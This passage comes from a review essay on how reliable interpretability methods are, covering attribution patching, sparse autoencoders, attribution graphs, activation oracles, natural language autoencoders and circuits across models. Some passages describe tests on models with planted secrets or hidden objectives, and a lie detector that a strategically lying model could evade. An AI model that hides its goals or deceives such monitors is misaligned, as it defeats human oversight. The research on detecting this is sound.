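where the gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes with each number in a. One forward pass on each prompt supplies a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, give the same count, two forward passes and one backward pass per input, for a widely used variant.

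The estimate extends the slope at a in a straight line, so it fails when the output curves on the way to a′. This can happen with attention. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change to its query makes almost no difference and the gradient is close to zero, but the full patch may still move the attention to a different token. *AtP* (2024) reports many important queries and keys that attribution patching had missed, and reduces the problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the rest. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimated and true effects were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects.

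Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. For attribution patching on Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% on indirect object identification and 53% on factual recall. They trace most of it to the term that the straight line omits,

½ δᵀHδ

where H contains the second derivatives of M, and they calculate this term with an additional backward pass. To save time, they do so only where it is large relative to the original estimate. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the correction in five steps cut the error on indirect object identification to 3.5%. On factual recall the error remained at 49%, so the correction is no general substitute for patching.

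A sensible compromise is to screen all components with the estimate, then patch the most promising ones exactly. This catches overestimates but not components that the estimate missed, so the researcher should also patch a random sample of the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) goes further by using a few exact results to correct the other estimates.

### When the effect is real but the explanation is wrong

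Even an exact measurement of an ablation's effect can mislead, because later components may compensate for the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for entire attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single heads, in several model families and sizes and on ordinary text. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of the removed component's effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6. Researchers cannot correct for this by scaling up the result, because Rushing and Nanda found that the compensation varied considerably between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. They can instead ablate the suspected backups along with the head, or use denoising, which detects a component even when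 another could replace it.

An intervention can also produce activations that the model would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point in the disc, (r, 0), with the vertical coordinate of another, (0, r), gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate is within its normal range. In real networks, they found that patching along an average difference, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and patching a learned subspace, all common methods, also shift activations away from those the model normally produces. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that normal inputs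 don't, especially when the resulting output is the one the researcher predicted.

The risk is greatest when the researcher can choose the size of the change, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied features by as much as 15. Trying a range of sizes helps, because an effect that is visible at values found in ordinary text and grows steadily from there is much better evidence than one that appears suddenly at an extreme value. Zero ablation doesn't allow this, because it always sets the activation to zero. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, recommends reading zero-ablation results together with a measure of how far the activations have diverged.

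Another control for disruption is to add random directions of equal size. If they change the behaviour as much as the chosen direction does, the effect probably has little to do with the concept. Passing this test doesn't show that a direction has much influence. In the Gemma experiment, the features that ranked high only for the probe had little influence, even though they flipped six times as many answers as random features.

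Methods that learn which part of an activation to patch have a subtler problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a network that has three hidden units and simply returns its input x. The hidden activations are

h = (x, 0, x)

and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit normally carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but is normally always 0. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5 only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for x = 5, even though the patch left the third unit unchanged. The patch produced it by using the variation in the first unit to change the second.

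Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a desired way. In the indirect object task, DAS found a direction in one MLP that appeared to carry the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased that preference, by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Under the same test, the effect of a second direction, in the residual stream, fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as genuine.

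Wu and colleagues dispute the idea of a dormant pathway. They argue that one could equally describe the MLP as containing two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such directions.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) provides a control that does not depend on who is right. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching the perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remaining parts must move the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they copied the entire final activation from one film review to another, then copied only the part along a single direction that DAS had learned. Copying that part alone moved the output three times as far. The usual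 training objective rewards ever larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input. Researchers should therefore report the whole-activation patch beside any learned one. An excess should not count as extra evidence, but it does not prove an illusion either, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also had a larger effect than its whole-activation patch (140.7% against 123.6%).

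The score also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original activation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of measure and the way the prompt is corrupted can change the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a method that adds random noise to the input. With slightly less noise than in the original experiment, the model could still give the right answer. Mueller and colleagues prefer activations from a real alternative prompt, because each component then takes only values it could actually have. This is a good default, but a finding that holds only with this method is fragile. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with a second type of ablation, such as replacing activations with their average.

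### Circuits that depend on the prompts

A circuit can pass all these tests and still describe only the prompts used to find it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) examined four tasks in GPT-2 small and two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote several forms of each task, for example with three people instead of two, or a passive sentence instead of an active one. For each form, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections, then tested it on new prompts in the other forms. Their faithfulness score has the same structure as the patching score, but with the circuit running alone in place of the patched run and a model with every component ablated in place of the corrupted run.

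| Model | Pairs of forms tested | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66 | 26 | 37 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60 | 14 | 43 | 3 |

In one task, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing only the first position would have missed this drop.

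Mixing the prompts does not solve the problem, because the search can merge two mechanisms into one circuit that scores well. In Llama, Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a half-and-half mixture of addition and box questions. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits.

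This seems to conflict with the copying circuits in Pythia, which differed in their connections but worked on one another's inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. But they varied only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed the form of the question, which is more likely to change the computation. Both results suggest judging circuits by whether they transfer, since shared connections are a poor guide. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

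Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores and finding one circuit per group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated the two forms. For the other pairs, the circuits it produced were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups. Errors in the attribution scores also affect the grouping, so the groups are hypotheses to test.

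### A minimum set of tests

Suppose a researcher claims that a chat model uses a certain direction to decide whether to refuse a request. No standard protocol exists, but the failures above suggest that the claim should pass at least these tests:

- Removing the direction makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.
- The effect appears at doses within the range found on ordinary prompts, and random directions of equal size do not reproduce it.
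- Performance on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or translation, stays about the same.
- The result survives a second type of ablation. If a training procedure found the direction, the researcher also reports the effect of patching the whole activation.
- All of this holds on requests that played no part in finding the direction, including other topics, phrasings and languages.

If adding the direction has an effect but removing it does not, the researcher can claim that the direction can be used to control the model, but not yet that the model itself uses it. To support a claim about a circuit, the researcher must also show that a circuit found on one form of the task works on other forms when only the selected connections are kept. If it fails on some forms, the researcher should limit the claim to the forms where it works.

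## Are sparse autoencoders and other learned descriptions faithful to the model?

Patching and ablation act on the model that a claim is about. But many claims about large models come from a second network trained to describe the model. Its description can leave out part of what the model computes and can also contain structure that comes from the second network's training, so researchers have to test it against the model.

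### Sparse autoencoders from toy models to Claude

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to superposition, the overlap between the directions of different features. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published toy models of superposition on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, and said that one can fully understand why a neuron in these models responds to unrelated concepts. The researchers knew what the features were because they had supplied them. When features rarely occurred together, a toy model could store five of them in two dimensions, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

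Nobody has such a list for a language model, so an SAE tries to learn one. From an activation h, it computes the strength f of each feature and a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. A larger λ gives a shorter but less accurate description of each activation. Neither term depends on what later layers do with h. An error can therefore be small and still lie along a direction to which those layers are very sensitive.

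In 2023, Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found thousands of features that were mostly easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024, it applied SAEs with up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a deployed model. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge in unrelated answers, so at least some features affect what the model does. The 2024 SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

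### What "98% of the loss recovered" omits

Researchers often judge an SAE by inserting its reconstructions into the running model and measuring the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE inserted is 2.2, and the loss with the layer's output set to zero is 12.0. The "loss recovered" is

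(12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98%

The score is high partly because the SAE is compared with a zeroed layer, which is easy to beat. Zeroing the layer makes the model worse than guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 11.5. An SAE that raised the loss to 4.0 would still score 80%, even though it would ruin the model for most purposes.

The remaining 0.2 is also a large gap, because loss falls slowly as training computation increases. Under a power law that OpenAI researchers fitted in 2020, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 would take nearly seven times as much computation. OpenAI saw the same problem with a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4. The SAE recovered about 98% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

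Average loss can also hide large errors on a small share of tokens. If the loss rises by 4.0 on 5% of tokens and is unchanged on the rest, the average rises by only 0.2, but the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 55 on the affected 5%. Those might be the tokens that require a rare fact or a step of reasoning, which are often the ones an investigator cares about.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

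An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, but not how the model computed them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was serving at the time. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLPs, then substituted these features for the MLP neurons to build a replacement model.

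The substitution is far from perfect. In a smaller network that Anthropic used to develop the method, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. For each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues therefore add an error term at every layer and position:

MLP output = sum of feature contributions + error

They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each position, and hold them fixed. The resulting model gives the same output as Haiku on that prompt because the researchers have supplied whatever was missing, so the matching output is not evidence that the features are right. The error terms do show how much the features fail to explain. With the attention patterns fixed, the researchers can trace what a head moved but not why it attended to that position.

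From this model they calculate an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the connections are their effects on one another. They remove minor nodes and group similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

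Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, those for "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so they could not adjust them to fit. (The same method produced their account of how Haiku adds two numbers.)

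Some of the agreement is automatic, however, because the researchers hold the activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. After that layer, mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the predicted effect, and indirect effects in the graph may not exist in Haiku. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also suppress features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values, which may create activations that the model never produces by itself.

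Lindsey and colleagues found their attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from these successes. In poems, they found features for a planned rhyme about half the time. The model may not have planned the other rhymes, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. We can therefore learn little about the model from a failed graph, but a good graph together with a successful intervention is decent evidence about one prompt.

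### Random networks, different seeds and ordinary neurons

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights and found that the features scored about as highly on automated labelling as features from the trained models. This is possible because text already has a lot of structure, and random weights preserve some of it. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "the" is easy to label in either kind of model. Features from the trained models did seem more abstract, but this did not raise their scores. To show that a feature reflects something the model learned, researchers need to run the same analysis on a model with random weights.

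The list of features also depends on the SAE's random starting values. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only these values. The SAEs each had about 131,000 features and shared only 30% of them. The other features may still be useful, since several lists can describe the same activations. But a researcher who finds no "deception" feature has learned little, because another training run might have produced one.

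Mueller and colleagues used their benchmark, MIB, to test whether SAE features help locate a known variable inside a model. In the sum 12 + 9, for example, one variable might be whether to carry a 1. A method rewrites the activation as features and selects those that appear to encode the variable. The researchers then replace only those features' values with their values from a run on another sum. If the selection is right, the output should change as it would if only that variable had changed.

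Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from labelled examples, performed best. SAEs learn without labels, so it would be unfair to fault them for doing worse. But SAE features also did no better than what Mueller and colleagues call neurons, which are the individual dimensions of the activation, with no learning involved. The comparison covered only variables that the researchers had specified beforehand, so it does not measure how well SAEs suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which may be their main use.

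### Making the model itself sparse

OpenAI has tried to avoid needing a separate description by training language models that are easier to read. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed components to find the smallest circuit that could do a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

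The circuit for this task is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in an early MLP responds to quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Across the tasks studied, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with a similar loss.

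These models are much too inefficient to serve to users, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study an existing dense model, they train a sparse model alongside it with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between the two models at every layer. They train the bridges so that a computation can start in one model, continue in the other and still predict text well. A researcher can then change an interpretable neuron's activation in the sparse model, translate the change, and apply it to the dense one.

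Gao and colleagues demonstrated this on a few simple behaviours and called the results preliminary. When bridges are used, the sparse model is again a proxy for the dense one, because the two models could make the same predictions through different computations. The translated intervention at least tests the claim on the dense model, but nobody has shown that this works on a model of the size people use.

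### Putting activations into words

Unlike SAE features, activation oracles need no labelling, because they answer questions about activations in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle by further training a copy of the model it was meant to read. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and, after an early layer, add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

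h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives every added vector the same length as the activation it is added to. The oracle learns from about a million examples. In most of them, it has to produce the words just before or after the activations. Others are questions about the instructions the target had received, or yes-or-no questions about a text.

Karvonen and colleagues built oracles for three open-weight chat models and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then tested them on models with planted secrets. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Although the oracle's training included no activations from models with secrets, it identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations.

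Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) contains two language models, which both start as copies of the target. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises

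‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR is the reconstructor. The training corrects the reconstructor directly and rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to good reconstructions. Without preparation, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. At that point the reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. The finished NLAs, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, explained 60–80%.

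Investigators have confirmed some of the method's findings. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts mentioned the target language well before the answer began, as though the model had taken the user for a native speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

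### Detecting invented explanations

A fluent description can come from the describing model instead of the activation. An oracle trained to predict nearby words can reconstruct those words and guess an answer from them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a series of tests of the published Qwen3 oracles, calls this "text inversion". The paper controls for this with pairs of maths problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary number. The target model's solutions to both contained identical neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to". When asked about the activations on these phrases, the oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information. If the activations on these phrases carry the difference between the two versions, as the test assumes, the oracle did not use it.

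When the researchers steered the target very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle did detect the change before it was visible in the text. But 49.4% of its answers about reasoning problems were vague or generic. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, including using activations from several layers and positions, and training on text that the target wrote. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also not reliable evidence that the concept is absent. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that, after further training on a concept, gave confident answers that did not name it, although another oracle could still recover it from the same activations.

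NLAs have a related weakness, because their training objective rewards any text that lets the reconstructor identify the activation, even a false one. If the verbaliser mentions a particular Korean king whenever the input concerns Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to map the king's name to the correct activation, and both score well even if the input never mentions him. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction therefore measures whether the text contains enough information, not whether it is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, and simple probes were still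 better at classifying the same activations.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured both properties in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. They split each explanation into separate claims and had a language model check them against the input. Another judge saw only the explanation and had to choose the true continuation of the input from ten candidates.

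| Model described | Claims the input contradicts or does not support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The explanations were very informative but mostly unsupported by the input. For example, one input gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA produced several other names for him. Judging claims against the input is somewhat harsh, because a claim about the model's prediction of the next text could be true of the model without appearing in the input. Even so, a reader probably can't rely on an individual claim without checking it.

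Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their Claude NLAs trained. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open-weight models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, so each result may be correct for the systems it covers.

Lek and colleagues also identify information that the usual reward misses. For activations of length 1, the reconstructor's lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all activations that fit the explanation. If four equally likely activations point left, right, up and down, the explanation "horizontal" rules out two, but left and right still average to zero, so the error remains 2 and the explanation gets no reward. Their alternative reward gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and favors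 explanations that help remove the noise. This kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but like the usual reward, it does not directly reward truth.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read an explanation, they compare its factual claims with the input, trust general themes more than names or quotations, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, since true claims recurred more often in their tests. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. All these rules are based on claims about the input text, but researchers also apply them to claims about what the model is thinking, which they can't compare with any text. Such claims could also recur at neighbouring tokens because of a bias in the verbaliser, even if they are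 false.

In one causal test of faithfulness, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half of the time, and some of the endings were odd.

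Their second experiment is better evidence, because the edit did not contain the desired answer. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's text and steering with the difference produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector. But the model's original preference for even numbers was fragile and did not seem to appear through Anthropic's public API, so the result may not describe how the model behaves for users.

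Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims by changing how a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen3-8B was trained. At the end of training, they briefly rewarded claims that a judge could verify in the text and penalized false ones. Accuracy improved substantially. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and cautious, which can also reduce false claims.

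### Reconstruction scores and task scores

Bazzani and Mossing also found that NLAs can become less useful as their reconstruction improves. All their evaluations improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem or when the author of a passage had lived. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser replaced such information with details that helped reconstruction more.

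This supports an argument that one of the main SAE research groups had already accepted. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends judging methods by what they let researchers do with modern models. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction at a given sparsity, and later regretted it. A perfect score would have been informative but seemed unattainable, and nobody could say what a somewhat better but still imperfect score meant.

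Testing SAEs on tasks gave clearer answers. The team had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were useful for finding things nobody had expected, such as features for whether the model recognises a person or place. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they want to study should usually build a dataset for it instead of using an SAE, and it made SAEs a lower priority. It now recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

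Google DeepMind calls these tests "proxy tasks", because they stand in for problems with future models, and warns against optimising for them too hard. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a proxy task and still miss a model that lies strategically. The team also says that tasks need not be narrow or practical, and they can include predicting the result of an intervention or discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

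Critics reply that in practice researchers will pursue the task score instead of understanding. Research on activations is slow and expensive, but under this policy it competes with faster, cheaper methods that use only text. Work that reveals how a model represents something may be abandoned because a good prompt scores higher, and a tool that improves the score may survive even though nobody knows why it works. Critics give NLAs as an example, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given phrase.

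The critics' concern about incentives is valid, and better tasks would only partly address it. A task can reward understanding directly by requiring a prediction about the model's internals, but few existing tasks do. The choice of task can also change whether a tool appears useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an NLA to an AI agent investigating a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden objective. With the NLA, the agent could identify the objective without access to the training data, while SAEs did not help. However, the NLA's verbaliser had started as a copy of that same model, so the information may have come from the verbaliser's own weights instead of the activations.

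Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that arose naturally in two chat models, Gemma-3-27B-IT and Qwen3-8B. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles than with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but NLA texts described a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

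The agent could read activations but not change them, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. The result therefore counts against treating a description of an activation as an explanation of why the model behaved as it did, but not against using these tools to form hypotheses and then testing them, which is how Anthropic found the mistranslated training examples.

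## Do circuits found in small models recur in larger or differently built ones?

The best-understood circuits come from models small enough for researchers to patch every component. Anyone who uses such a circuit to explain a larger, deployed model assumes that the larger model does the task the same way. Researchers can test this assumption on open-weight models, but they first have to decide what "the same way" means.

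### Five kinds of correspondence

An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Two models that differ only in their random starting values have no reason to use the same numbered head for the same job, so a circuit written down as a list of heads describes one model only. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in different models could still correspond:

- Function: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
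- Position: they sit in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through the network.
- Development: they appear after a similar amount of training.
- Relation: they connect to other components in the same way, for example by reading the output of a particular type of earlier head.
- Configuration: they correspond to similar regions or geometric structures in the space of weights or activations.

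Trott regards only function as strictly necessary, but the others can make a finding more useful. If a type of head always appeared halfway through the network, a researcher would know where to look for it in a new model.

He tested development and position on a very simple component, a head that attends to the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

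where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that goes from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. Trott calculated this score on ten English stories, at 16 points in training, for nine versions of Pythia at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

In all four model sizes, heads with strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two versions of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, and their attention to the previous token rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Their position was less predictable, since even among the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

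The agreement on timing is striking, but all these models learned from the same data, so it may not extend to models trained on other data. The timing is also approximate, because EleutherAI saved no snapshots between steps 512 and 1,000. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so he has not shown that they have the same function.

### Stable algorithms, changing heads

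Tigges and colleagues had already tracked what model components do over the course of training. They first worked out how Pythia-160M identifies the indirect object at the end of training. In the last step, name-mover heads copy "Mary", and copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name, "John". S-inhibition heads help the name-movers find "Mary" by turning their attention away from "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that respond to the repetition.

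For each step, the researchers ablated the heads in question and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Once the circuit had formed, they stayed stable through the rest of training. They were also high in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The individual heads were much less stable. One head in Pythia-160M became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The claim that this head moves names was therefore true only briefly, even though the model continued to use name-movers.

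Unlike Pythia-160M, the larger models also used duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components, depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues took the algorithm from one model and looked for it in the others, so a share of 50% is compatible with other mechanisms that they did not look for. They caution that they studied a single model family, and that harder tasks might permit more varied solutions.

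Evidence from other families is mixed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that a group of three to six induction heads was necessary for copying in every model tested, including Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. But a companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), found less agreement on more complicated tasks. For indirect object identification, previous-token heads had the largest effect in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-mover heads in OLMoE. Across four tasks and three models, no two of the 12 combinations shared both the leading type of head and the size of its effect.

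That standard is demanding, because two models could contain all the same types of head and differ only in how much each type contributes. The result is therefore compatible with the stability that Tigges and colleagues found within Pythia. But it would be unwise to monitor only the type of head that was most important in a different model family.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) provides a closer match. It studies prompts whose example sums are all one too high, so the model has to add one to the usual answer. The paper describes three groups of attention heads involved in this task. Path patching tests showed all three again in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, although the evidence for one group was weaker in Mistral.

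### Chinchilla and multiple-choice questions

Some behaviours have no small-model circuit to compare because small models can't reliably perform the task. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, which requires deciding which answer is right and producing the letter beside it. On a standard test with four options, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, barely better than guessing.

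The usual methods worked on Chinchilla, a much larger model with 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Just 45 of these components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's score. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance, at least on six topics that the researchers chose because Chinchilla did well on them.

The most interesting components were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise that letter's score. Because these heads attend to the letters and not to the answers, Lieberum and colleagues ruled out an alternative that one might have expected, which is closer to a known small-model mechanism. In that alternative, the model attaches each letter to the text of its answer and then looks up the text.

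They then tried to explain how the heads choose the letter. They could compress the queries and keys at the relevant positions to three dimensions without harming performance, and they guessed that these dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list". The compressed version worked about as well when they changed the punctuation between the options, with no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, however, it recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads hardly seemed to contribute. The dimensions therefore seem to represent partly the position in a list and partly the particular letters A to D, so the explanation transferred less well to a slightly different prompt than the methods did to a large model.

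### Induction heads and in-context learning

The induction head, which completes repeated patterns, has as strong a case as any component for recurring across models. Suppose a text mentions "Priya Raman" and later "Priya" alone. A previous-token head in an early layer has already recorded, at the position of "Raman", that the preceding token was "Priya". At the second "Priya", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Raman" and raise its score as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together. Barez and colleagues describe one head of each type as sufficient in a two-layer model without MLPs, and note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

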